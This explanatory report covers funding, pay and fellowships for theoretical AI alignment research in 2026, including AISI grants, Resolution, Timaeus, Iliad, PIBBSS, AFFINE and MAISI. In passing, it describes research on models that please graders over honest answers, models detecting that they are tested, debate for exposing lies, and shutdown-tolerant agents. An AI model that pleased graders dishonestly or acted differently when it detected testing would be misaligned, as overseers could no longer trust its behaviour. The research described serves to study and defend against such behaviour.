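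An essay shows what its author thinks is important and how well they answer objections, but readers who agree on every fact in it can still disagree about its quality. One of Forethought's best-known papers is about whether AI progress would speed up once AI systems did the research. Progress would accelerate if software efficiency doubled more than once for each doubling of total research effort, and slow down if it doubled less than once. A critic commenting on Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems* pointed out that the estimates for computer vision ran from 0.8 to 2.4 doublings, and asked what finding would make Forethought decide that a major part of its research was wrong. An employer could reasonably see the paper as a careful treatment of a hard question or as too much theory built on weak data.

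References help with this problem, but they can also spread one opinion through a small field. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who gives out grants through Manifund, supported Forethought although he had "not personally engaged much" with its work. He relied partly on the good opinion of people he respected. That is sensible for a busy donor, but hiring the same way would favour people who already knew the right referees.

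A work test gives an unknown candidate a fairer chance. Open Philanthropy tried Carlsmith out for three months before hiring him, and one of his projects was to estimate what the foundation had achieved by funding campaigns for cage-free eggs. The subject had nothing to do with AI, so the foundation could see how he handled an unfamiliar question. Zhang was a visiting scholar at Forethought before becoming a research fellow, which gave both sides a similar chance to see whether the work suited him. Months of working together probably give the best evidence of whether someone suits this kind of job, but they are expensive for the employer, and the candidate may have to leave other work without knowing whether a job offer will follow.

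## The UK Alignment Project and Sequent Research

Mathematicians with permanent university jobs can keep them while working on alignment, using grants that pay for students, postdocs and some of their own time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offered such grants through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025. In June 2026, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and several colleagues founded Sequent Research, a nonprofit that employs theorists directly. They soon renamed it Resolution.

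### Budget and selection

The Alignment Project started with £15 million, or about $20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had put around $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The early partners included Canadian and British public bodies, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, and the total rose to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

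AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average works out at about £450,000, though part of that may be computing credits instead of cash.

Most applicants failed at the first stage, where they had 500 words to describe the problem, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week for judging these applications. Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks improving their proposals with an AISI researcher, who had no vote in the final decision.

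Every project had to meet five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and a capable team. Actionability meant clear, tangible outputs and a plan for getting people to use them. A statistician proposing a new bound on error rates could probably meet that standard, but it would have been harder for someone like Alex Altair, who declined to say when agent foundations research would produce results.

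### How much went to theory

AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiments. Its *Our priority research areas* puts the most theoretical subjects first, and the section on learning theory includes problems from Vanessa Kosoy's agenda and the work of Timaeus. One of Kosoy's problems concerns agents that consider every possible computer program as an explanation of what they observe. Theorists can prove strong results about such agents, but no computer could run one. AISI asks for a more limited set of hypotheses that still favours simple explanations and lets an agent find the best plan in a reasonable time.

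AISI's announcement describes three of the projects but doesn't give the share of awards that went to theory. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four more at Canadian universities, and *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* (Stanford MS&E) describes two. Another project is at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany. The last column below is a rough classification based on these short descriptions.

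| Lead researchers | Subject | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, Yale and MIT | Rules and incentives for controlling AI systems | Theory |
| Ben Van Roy, Stanford | A mathematical model of how training produces a misaligned system | Theory |
| John Duchi, Stanford | What data agents need to reflect honest human preferences | Probably theory |
| Zhijing Jin, Toronto | Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents | Probably theory |
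| Linglong Kong, Alberta | Whether corrective training is a trustworthy safeguard | Mixed |
| Bei Jiang, Alberta | Estimating the rates of very rare failures | Mixed |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | A training method with more predictable results | Mixed |
| Yonatan Kahn, Toronto | Simulated physics data for testing theories of learning | Mixed |
| LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio | An AI system designed to be safe and less agent-like | Mostly empirical |
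| Three group leaders at the ELLIS Institute | Whether models can tell that someone is testing them | Empirical |

Four of the ten projects look mainly theoretical, and four more have a substantial theoretical part. The ten aren't a reliable guide to the other 50, because AISI picked its three examples to show the programme's range and the other seven come from institutions that published announcements. None of the ten is obviously agent foundations. Jiang's project is close to the Alignment Research Center's work on failures too rare to find by testing, but it uses standard statistical tools for rare events instead of a new theory of what happens inside a network.

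### Working on alignment from a university job

The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host institution for the whole grant, so most doctoral students could join a project but not lead one. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if AISI funded them directly. The funding could cover a professor's time, postdocs, doctoral students, travel and some overheads. It could pay a student for work on the project, but not for a full four-year doctorate.

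The ELLIS grant, for example, supports five full-time researchers for two years. The Canadian awards are much smaller, at $165,000 (presumably Canadian) for one year, with a possible second year. If a postdoc costs a British university £90,000 a year including overheads, the average award of £450,000 would pay for two postdocs for two and a half years.

A professor takes little risk with such a grant. If the funder loses interest, the professor still has a salary and can continue more slowly or change subject. By contrast, when MIRI's leaders lost hope in agent foundations, the researchers working on it lost their jobs. Postdocs on an Alignment Project grant are less secure than professors because their contracts may end with the grant. Two years is also less time than Altair expected to need for a first substantial paper.

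The terms are also easier for a university than for a small organisation. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the host has reported its progress, so the salaries first have to come from other funds. The agreement is with the university, and AISI ends it if the lead researcher moves to another university. This is a risk for junior academics, who often have to move to get their next job, but matters little to a tenured professor who plans to stay.

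AISI also wanted projects to start about two weeks after signing the agreement. An applicant pointed out that nobody can recruit a postdoc that quickly, and AISI replied that proposals could include time for hiring. Independent researchers could apply, and AISI said it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive the money. The lead applicant needed an employment contract, so an independent researcher like Abram Demski would presumably have had to become an employee of that organisation.

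The applications suggest that many academics are willing to work on alignment if someone pays for it, but they don't show how many were interested before funding was available. A new course is a different sort of evidence, because it usually takes a professor much more preparation than teaching an established subject. In 2026 Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania known for his work on privacy and fairness in algorithms, offered a course on the mathematical foundations of alignment. This shows that a respected theorist thought the subject had enough mathematics for a course, and that his university let him teach it. Some of the students may find thesis topics in it. But one course can't show that other universities will offer similar ones, that departments will hire specialists in the subject, or that the students will still be working on it in five years.

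AISI said in February 2026 that applications for a second round would open that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The alignment team that ran the first round had lost at least three people, including Irving, which may have made a second round difficult.

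### Timaeus as an employer

Resolution's other founders came from Timaeus, which began in 2023 as a remote organisation whose researchers met mainly in online seminars. In 2025 Timaeus advertised for research leads, scientists and engineers at $70,000 to $140,000 a year, depending on experience and location. It later encouraged staff to gather in Berkeley, Melbourne or London. Daniel Murfet, its head of research, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics.

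Timaeus specialises in singular learning theory, an attempt to explain why a network learns one solution and not another that fits the data equally well. A network's loss measures its error on the training data. Around a solution with a low loss, the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε higher is roughly proportional to ε^λ when ε is small, where λ is called the learning coefficient. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ equals d/2. In a neural network, many different settings compute the same function, so λ can be much smaller. A small λ means that relatively many nearby settings fit the data almost as well.

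For a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule on n training examples, the theory gives each solution a score of approximately nL + λ log n, where L is its average loss. The learner favours the solution with the lowest score. If a function that answers honestly matches one that says whatever a grader would approve of on every training example, the two have the same L and only λ differs. If λ is higher by 1 for the honest function, then after 10,000 examples the learner favours the other one by a factor of about 10,000, ignoring constants. If the functions have different losses, the learner eventually favours the more accurate one, but it may favour a less accurate one with a lower λ while there is little data. It can then switch abruptly as more data comes in.

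In its list, AISI asks whether measuring λ during training could predict sudden changes in a model's abilities or honesty. Developers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayes' rule, so it is unclear how much of the theory applies. But researchers can estimate λ in real networks, and Murfet's group has applied the theory to models with billions of parameters. Agent foundations researchers have no comparable results to show funders who want to see work on existing models.

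### The founding of Resolution

Of the founding team's seven members, Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from AISI, and Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. They changed the name two weeks after the launch because, as Irving wrote in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, a friend had started a company called Sequent about a month before them. The main office is in Berkeley, and some researchers work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

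Resolution aims to give people good reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, to expect that it will be safe. Its founders think frontier labs mostly fix problems as they appear, using methods that work but don't show when they will fail. They also think the labs have concentrated on too few approaches, nearly all empirical. They considered joining a lab but decided not to, partly because it would be easier to speak out from outside if they found only obstacles.

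Its research on debate shows how the two groups' work might fit together. In debate, a method that Irving helped invent, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. A theorist might prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no debater can do better by changing only its own strategy, but that proof is useless if training never reaches the equilibrium. Learning theory might show which equilibria training can reach and how to change it to reach a safe one. Resolution expects its theorems to rest on assumptions that real networks don't fully satisfy, and plans experiments to see how much that matters.

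Resolution also wants AI systems to do much of the research. Its founders argue that theory makes this safer because researchers can check an idea with both a proof and an experiment, and one may catch a mistake the other misses. They admit that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, which neither check settles, and they aren't confident that automated research will work in time. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since the launch, which strengthens the case for automating proofs but is weaker evidence of whether they can choose the right definitions.

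The founders hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million in base funding and $52 million more that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The full grant is about two and a half times everything MIRI took in from 2013 to 2024.

If Resolution had 60 staff costing an average of $450,000 each, it would spend $27 million a year on them. The base grant would then last four years without any spending on computers, but Resolution plans to spend heavily on those too. Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far, and every team would be at risk if Coefficient Giving withdrew its support. Resolution wants to raise larger sums from several sources after it has shown results.

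### Advertised posts and pay

Resolution has advertised for researchers, engineers, security specialists and operations staff. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* and the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* list the same salaries for work in Berkeley. The remote salaries are for engineers, who can work remotely for Resolution only in exceptional cases.

| Level | In Berkeley | Remote |
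|---|---|---|
| L3 | $236,000 | $141,000 |
| L4 | $346,000 | $208,000 |
| L5 | $451,000 | $270,000 |
| L6 | $670,000 | $402,000 |
| L7 | $930,000 | $738,000 |

A research scientist who can run a well-defined project usually starts at L3 or L4, and one who can lead a larger, less defined area would probably start at L5. The lowest remote salary is slightly above the top of Timaeus's 2025 range, and the lowest Berkeley salary is above what Forethought offered senior research fellows. Resolution says it won't match the equity that frontier labs offer, but it has greatly narrowed the salary gap. This should help it recruit people who would otherwise choose a lab mainly for the money.

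The philosophy posts are among the best-paid openings for conceptual researchers. One proposed topic is what words such as "honesty" should mean when developers train a model. A model trained to make only true statements can still mislead someone by leaving out an important fact, so an experimenter would need to know which kind of honesty to measure. Other topics include the character an AI system should have and which parts of philosophy people should avoid delegating to AI. Some projects will be mainly conceptual, but Resolution wants philosophers interested in connecting their arguments with experiments. Someone who wants to work only on abstract arguments might prefer Forethought.

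Applicants need a relevant doctorate or a record of rigorous research. They submit a CV and a cover letter of up to 500 words, then have a short interview and take a paid, timed work test. Resolution may hold further conversations with them before it contacts their references. People moving from another field can apply if they explain why they want to work on alignment, so the posts are open to academic philosophers who have never published on it.

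Resolution has also hired an agent foundations team. Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists Gillen, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni as its members. They plan to continue in the spirit of MIRI's old team, with projects on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. Gillen thinks, as MIRI's leaders did, that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. He thinks slowing or stopping the race to superintelligence is a higher priority than technical work in general, but still sees value in building the knowledge alignment will need.

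Gillen also worried that research on automating alignment might speed up AI progress in general. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid this by using existing abilities instead of improving them. He wrote that the team's arrival should not be taken as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does. Resolution's research directors report to Irving but have substantial freedom over their teams' research and hiring, which makes such disagreement easier to accommodate.

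### New posts or the same people

Most of the people who have joined Resolution so far were already working on alignment. All seven founders came from AISI or Timaeus, and Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant had been at MIRI. Four of the founders came from Timaeus, which had eight people in 2025 by Stephen McAleese's count, and other researchers followed them. For Timaeus, this looks more like a merger with a much larger budget than the creation of new jobs.

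The former MIRI researchers already worked on agent foundations, but Demski and Eisenstat had depended on donations and grants. They now have an employer with enough money to keep them for several years if it wants to. Each person AISI hires to replace those who left would add a researcher to the field, but each vacancy it leaves unfilled would cancel out one of Resolution's new jobs.

Resolution's plans for growth would make a larger difference. At launch it aimed for the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. An AI-written summary in the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff* gives a much faster target of more than 60 within six months. If half of 60 staff were theoretical or conceptual researchers, Resolution would need 30 of them, and the field had perhaps a few dozen full-time theorists in 2025. It could hardly find them all among existing alignment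 theorists without hiring away most of the researchers at other groups. The Alignment Research Center and the institute that Jacob Tsimerman is setting up are also hiring. Many of Resolution's researchers would therefore have to come from universities, frontier labs or other research fields.

The founders acknowledge that they may be worsening the shortage of experienced researchers for other new organisations. They don't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, though Gillen's team hopes to take interns and junior researchers later. They have asked for ideas about creating jobs like postdocs for young researchers with their own agendas. Until such jobs exist, the most experienced theorists could be better paid than ever but have less time to train newcomers. Part of the $52 million depends on successful hiring, which gives Resolution a reason to recruit quickly, and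 people already in the field are the quickest to recruit.

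## Fellowships at Iliad, PrincInt and AFFINE

Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who need much mentoring, and the Alignment Research Center usually takes newcomers as visitors first. A mathematician or philosopher who is new to alignment is therefore more likely to start with a fellowship or course, such as those run by Iliad, Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS) and AFFINE. Iliad and PrincInt together added four cohorts for late 2026, but most of their fellows have to find their own income afterwards.

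### Iliad's residency, course and fellowship

Iliad is a nonprofit that organises conferences on the mathematics of alignment, employs a few researchers and helps start new research groups. In January and February 2026 it ran a six-week pilot residency in London with PrincInt. PIBBSS said the typical applicant would be a doctoral or postdoctoral researcher in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, though equivalent experience would also qualify. Residents received between $6,000 and $15,000, depending on seniority. Exceptional applicants could take part remotely so they could keep an academic job.

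Residents worked with a mentor towards a research proposal, which is a more realistic goal for six weeks than a paper. The organisers offered 35 topics and marked 20 as more developed. Most of the 20 were about learning theory or current neural networks. Tiling and embedded agency, two of MIRI's old subjects, were among the other 15, so anyone who chose either would have had to do more of the groundwork.

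Iliad promised to help residents submit proposals to outside funders for another 6 to 24 months of support, and named Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and AISI. This help is useful to an academic who has never dealt with these funders, but it doesn't guarantee money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's five-month wait was more than three times the length of the residency. Iliad doesn't appear to have published how many residents got further funding.

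Iliad then replaced the residency with a course, the Iliad Intensive, and a longer period of mentored research, the Iliad Fellowship. Iliad's *Announcing* introduced both and offered people who did very well on the course a possible route into the fellowship.

The Intensive normally lasts four weeks, with about six and a half hours of learning a day. Each participant gets $5,000 for travel and housing. For the first course, in April 2026, Iliad admitted 16 of 40 applicants, and it was willing to take up to 30 in later rounds. It looks mainly for mathematical ability, usually from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. An organiser told one reader that their undergraduate calculus and probability, plus self-taught linear algebra and real analysis, would probably have been enough for admission in April.

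Iliad has published the course materials, which cover 20 subjects, one per day. The day on agent foundations includes Löb's theorem, tiling and logical induction, and another day covers singular learning theory, which Timaeus specializes in. On the debate day, students prove that a judge who can make only quick checks could, with the help of two ideally capable debaters, settle any problem that a computer can solve using a modest amount of memory. This includes problems that seem to take far too long to check directly.

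The materials also cover the standard argument for treating a rational agent as maximising a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, it pays to get C, pays again to get B and pays a third time to get A back, so it has lost three dollars and gained nothing. The April materials concluded that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it had a utility function.

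A reader objected that this conclusion is too strong, and the person who replied agreed. An agent may have no preference at all between some pairs of options. No utility function describes such an agent, but it can still avoid being exploited if it refuses any option worse than one it has already given up. This matters in practice because some proposals for AI systems that don't resist being switched off rely on gaps of this kind. Someone who completes the course should be able to follow such a dispute, though a month is probably too short to learn to raise these objections independently.

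The Fellowship is more selective, though it asks for roughly the same qualifications as the residency. It still aims at "a fleshed-out research proposal", according to *Iliad Fellowships in Applied Mathematics for AI Safety* (Ogar, 2026). The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Iliad Fellowship* also lists help securing 6 to 24 months of further funding. Fellows get $6,000 a month for travel and housing. MATS, a larger programme that covers experiments and governance as well, pays $6,400 a month and also provides housing, meals and travel.

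### The added cohorts

Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) listed its autumn programmes: four Intensives in Berkeley and London between August and November, and one Fellowship from 7 September to 4 December. Iliad then received so many good applications that it opened three more Fellowship cohorts (Iliad, 2026). The October cohort lasts 11 weeks. The other two last 14 weeks, from 2 November to 5 February and from 1 December to 5 March, with an optional two-week break at the end of the year. Fellows can choose between London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the application takes about ten minutes.

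Iliad's reason for adding them was that "timelines are short", meaning that very powerful AI may arrive soon, so it is better to bring people into the field now than next year. MIRI's leaders had used the same premise to argue for giving up on their theorists. The two organizations differed partly because much of the mathematics Iliad supports concerns neural networks that already exist, so it could be useful sooner than a general theory of agents. A three-month fellowship may also waste less money than a team of permanent staff if funding it turns out to be a mistake.

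PrincInt's main programme, still called the PIBBSS Fellowship, has run every summer since 2022 and pairs each fellow with an alignment researcher for about three months. It draws on a much wider range of subjects than Iliad, including neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics, linguistics and philosophy. Like Iliad, it is mainly for people with or near a doctorate but accepts others with comparable research experience. In summer 2026 PrincInt offered $4,000 a month plus housing support in London. CORAL recruits through this fellowship too.

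PIBBSS (2026) announced its first winter cohort, which will bring about 20 people to Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. The stipend is lower, at $3,000 a month, but fellows also get accommodation, meals on working days and a return flight. Applicants don't need a project. They submit a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words, then develop a proposal and find a mentor over several interviews.

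| Programme | Length | Support | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residency, January 2026 | Six weeks | $6,000 to $15,000 in total | Not published |
| Iliad Intensive | Three or four weeks | $5,000 in total | 16 in April 2026, later up to 30 |
| Iliad Fellowship | 11 to 14 weeks | $6,000 a month | Not published |
| PIBBSS Fellowship, London | About three months | $4,000 a month and housing support | 17 in 2025 |
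| PIBBSS Fellowship, Cape Town | About three months | $3,000 a month, housing, meals and flight | About 20 |
| AFFINE seminar | One month | Housing and meals, some help with travel | 30 |

Not all of these fellowships go to theorists. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* describes the projects of its 12 fellows in 2024, about half of which were mainly theoretical or conceptual. One fellow formalised how causes at one level of description relate to causes at another. Another studied experimentally how cooperation evolves among language models, and a third was a journalist learning about the field. PIBBSS noticed that the 2024 projects had more to do with current AI systems than those of 2023. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, written by a donor who gave $25,000, still describes it as mainly a supporter of "blue sky" research, some of which would probably fail but which could be critical if more practical methods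 did not work.

### AFFINE's month in a chateau

In 2024, AFFINE tried to become an umbrella organisation for MIRI's former theorists. Its 2026 seminar was for people who had not yet studied alignment in depth, and ran from 28 April to 28 May in a chateau at Hostačov in the Czech countryside. The main organiser, Mateusz Bagiński, was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024.

*One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) is AFFINE's funding appeal on Manifund. The organisers wanted the programme to produce more people who could work on the central difficulties of aligning a superintelligent system, explain them to governments, and start good organisations once money was plentiful. They did not expect new research within the month. Lucius Bushnaq, who later became a mentor, supported the appeal partly because MATS graduates often gave him the impression that they hadn't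 heard the basic case that alignment might be hard.

The budget was $179,520, including the organisers' own work, and a private funder covered it in February. That is about $6,000 for each of the 30 participants, the same as one month's allowance for an Iliad fellow. The organisers looked for technical skill, which could mean mathematics, philosophy or experience of founding a company, and for people who would want to help if they thought human extinction was likely. They also wanted decent team players. Richard Ngo, another future mentor, thought this last criterion was a bad way to choose scientists and might exclude some of the most interesting candidates. One organiser replied that they meant to keep out reckless or incurious people, not odd or argumentative ones.

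Bagiński and Roberts's *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* explains that the organisers opened an online version because so many people applied. At the chateau, participants mostly taught each other. They used an app to list topics they could explain and arranged sessions with people who wanted to learn them. The organisers thought there were too few good mentors to give every newcomer one, and that teaching a subject was a good way to understand it. AFFINE lists 19 mentors, including Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and Kaarel Hänni, though some of the 19 took part only briefly or remotely.

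Johannes Mayer criticised the plan on Manifund before becoming a mentor. He thought reading existing work would not teach people how to do research on a problem nobody can yet state properly. In his experience, students escape into learning linear algebra because it is hard but has a clear path, whereas alignment research often has no obvious next step. Bagiński answered that the seminar would focus on understanding the problem, and that research skills would come mainly in a later year-long fellowship.

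The organisers' retrospective suggests that Mayer had identified a real problem. The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. According to a participant, the organisers held a compulsory session halfway through and told everyone to stop producing things for show. The organisers concluded that it was best simply to say that the goal was ambitious theory and that nobody should expect much progress in a month. They also thought they had scheduled too many activities, and wanted a future seminar to begin with the hard problems and explain why existing ideas fail.

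A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 on average, and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. They were still in touch with about seven people each. The ratings show that people liked the seminar and felt they had learned a lot, but not whether they can now do better research. The organisers say they can't measure their main aim, which was to get people to think freely. Some participants wanted to go into governance or public communication rather than research. The organisers at first saw this as a mistake in selection, then decided that a theory seminar was a good place for such people.

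The year-long fellowship was meant for about ten of the participants. The full version would have cost $1,616,120 including the seminar. Without the seminar, that is about $144,000 per fellow, the same as Demski's annual budget. A minimal version needed only about $60,000 more than the seminar, but it would have housed just a few people cheaply in a residential centre in Blackpool and paid them very small stipends. After the seminar, AFFINE still hoped to start a longer fellowship and was seeking money to pay its three core organisers the minimum wage for two months. It planned a second seminar for January and was discussing a collaboration with the PIBBSS organisers.

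### What past fellows did next

PIBBSS counts more than 73 alumni, who have gone into government, universities, AI companies and independent research, but it doesn't say how many went into each. It says alumni also founded Simplex, a research group that uses mathematics from physics to study what neural networks represent. According to PIBBSS's report on 2024, one of that year's 12 fellows, Agustin Martinez Suñé, received an informal offer of a postdoctoral job. Yevgeny Liokumovich, who worked on singular learning theory, was already an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and planned to continue the collaboration, perhaps with doctoral students. PIBBSS says that several fellows had found ways to continue their research, but fellows also asked for more structured support after the programme. The report came out too soon to show where most of them would settle.

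For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay independently examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, including 31 from PIBBSS. About 80% of the 647 were still working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits, and 72 (11%) had gone on to do another fellowship. Three of the 31 PIBBSS alumni had done so, which is close to the average, though one more person would have raised the PIBBSS share by three percentage points.

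The 80% figure is encouraging but rough. Clay used AI tools to extract some of the data and judged by eye whether each person's work counted as AI safety. The profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field may be less likely to mention an AI safety fellowship on their profile. If all the missing alumni had left, the true figure would be between 27% and 40%. That is surely too pessimistic, because senior researchers also drop old fellowships from their profiles. The data doesn't separate theorists from everyone else, and someone working in AI safety may have a short grant rather than a job.

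Smaller theory programmes have had less visible results. The *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* lists a website and posts on LessWrong as the main external outcomes of a fellowship run by Dovetail, an agent foundations group. The fellowship's organiser also hoped that fellows had become better researchers, which is harder to measure.

Fellowships run by employers can lead more directly to a job, because the employer can hire the people it has trained. Anthropic reported that over 40% of the first cohort of its fellows programme joined the company full-time. Iliad and PrincInt have few research jobs to offer, so their fellows usually depend on other organisations to pay them. The closest to an exception are the two-year postdoctoral jobs that PrincInt advertised jointly with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, at 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year.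 The jobs are in the mathematics of interpreting neural networks, so they would suit a physicist or geometer better than someone who works on tiling.

### Why more fellows need not mean more posts

The number of people a field can support at one time depends on how many start receiving money each year and how long the money lasts. In a steady state, the relationship is

people funded at one time = people funded each year × years of funding for each

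Queueing theorists call this Little's law. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 fellows a year receive further funding for 15 months each, the midpoint of the 6 to 24 months that Iliad aims for. Anyone receiving money today must have started within the past 15 months, so 20 × 1.25, or 25 people, would be funded at any one time.

The formula doesn't include the number of people who complete a fellowship. Whether 40 people finish each year or 100, 20 get further funding (half or a fifth of them), and the field supports 25 people at a time. At Demski's rate of $144,000 a year, they would cost $3.6 million annually. After ten years, 200 people would have received funding, and 175 of them would have run out of it and needed another grant, a job or a different career.

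To raise the total, funders would have to spend more, either by supporting more people each year or by supporting each person for longer. If the same 20 entrants a year each received five years of funding instead of 15 months, 100 people would be at work at any one time, for $14.4 million annually. If each stayed for ten years, the field would need 200 posts, several times the number of full-time theorists it probably had in 2025.

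A fellowship adds less research time than its size suggests. Twenty people working for three months put in as much time as five people working all year, and fellows spend part of those months learning the subject and looking for their next grant. Courses can grow even faster than fellowships. If Iliad's four Intensives from August to November were each as large as the one in April, they would have taught 64 people in under four months.

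The calculation assumes a fixed number of grants, which may be wrong. Iliad expects funders to respond to good proposals from academics, and Resolution's plans alone could create dozens of jobs. If employers have money but can't find suitable people, training more fellows will fill more posts. The number filled will then depend on how many fellows meet employers' standards, and a three-month programme may not bring many fellows up to that level.

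Alumni can also create posts for others. AFFINE hopes that some of its participants will found organisations, and Iliad wants to help start groups like Timaeus and Simplex. Someone who raises enough money to employ five researchers creates more posts than five people who each win a grant. But few newcomers are ready to lead a research group after a few months.

### What a short programme can do

Short programmes are a cheap way to find out who is good at the work. AFFINE could fund 24 people for a month, at about $6,000 each, for what one year of Demski's research costs. Newcomers also learn whether they like alignment before they leave a career in physics or commit several years to a doctorate. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, someone who starts a doctorate now may finish too late to affect it, whereas an Iliad fellow can be working on a problem within months of applying.

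A four-week course can show that someone learns the mathematics quickly and enjoys it, but it takes longer to see whether they can choose a good problem and keep going when they have no idea what to do next. For the test to be useful, employers and funders also have to act on what they learn. MIRI's workshops were useful tests because MIRI could offer jobs to people who did well, while an excellent Iliad fellow may have to persuade a funder who has never watched them work.

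Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about seven years on alignment at MIRI, recommended funding AFFINE's seminar but strongly preferred that it come with the year-long fellowship. He thought learning to approach the central problems probably takes several years, with little feedback, so the groundwork from a one-month seminar might be partly wasted. Paul Rapoport, who had taken part in both MATS and PIBBSS, also favoured the seminar but worried that a full year could burn people out unless the organisers ran it very well.

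Even a fellow who does everything right faces the same problem. Three months at Iliad followed by 15 months of funding adds up to 18 months, half the time Alex Altair allowed for a first substantial paper in agent foundations.

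## Mathematicians recruited by MAISI, OpenAI and Anthropic

Iliad's fellowships mostly suit people near the start of a research career. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a new nonprofit called MAISI also recruited established mathematicians who could have stayed in permanent university jobs. The best known is Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto professor who won a Fields Medal in July for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, a problem in number theory and geometry.

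### Tsimerman at OpenAI and MAISI

After the award ceremony, Tsimerman, one of the four medallists, said he was about to start a job at OpenAI. He had been worried about AI for years, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper classifying the ways it could kill all or nearly all of humanity. Cohen (2026) reports in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* that he had also stopped accepting graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, because he wasn't sure what future mathematics had.

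Tsimerman thought a machine learning lab was the best place for him to work on safety. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026) quotes Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, who jokingly compared the appointment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". Ambrogioni's doubt is reasonable, because proving the André–Oort conjecture is very different from making a language model safe. Tsimerman argues in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* that nobody yet has the right ideas for a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are comfortable working on problems whose answers they don't know.

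Early reports differed on whether he was resigning from Toronto. Cohen described a leave of absence, as did Hemmadi's *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026), and Be Giant still called him a Toronto professor in September. mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026), which announced a podcast interview with him in August, places him on OpenAI's safety team.

In early September he announced that he had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) and would be its scientific director. Neither Hemmadi nor Be Giant mentions his leaving OpenAI, so he probably holds both jobs while on leave from the university. MAISI is not affiliated with any company, but if he still works for OpenAI, he could face a conflict of interest when the institute's results reflect badly on OpenAI's models or methods.

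### A semester in the Bay Area

MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with people building the most advanced models. The first full research semester begins in January 2027. The institute will run much like a mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. Tsimerman wants visitors to catch up quickly on existing theories instead of starting from scratch.

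The institute has $10 million in initial funding from Coefficient Giving. Hemmadi doesn't say how much visitors will earn, and some may keep their university salaries while others need MAISI to replace them. If pay, housing and travel came to $150,000 per visitor, a semester with 30 visitors would cost $4.5 million. The grant would cover two such semesters, leaving $1 million for permanent staff and other expenses.

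Thirty professors working for four months each would do ten person-years of work, but what they do after returning home could matter more. If each then spent a fifth of their working time on alignment, they would add the equivalent of six full-time researchers to a field that probably had a few dozen full-time theorists in 2025. They could also supervise students on alignment problems, which few mathematics departments have anyone to do.

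Mathematicians had already shown some interest in this kind of visit. The University of Sydney hosted a six-week programme on the mathematics of AI safety in November and December 2025. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* says that "many mathematicians want to contribute" but have no clear way to get involved.

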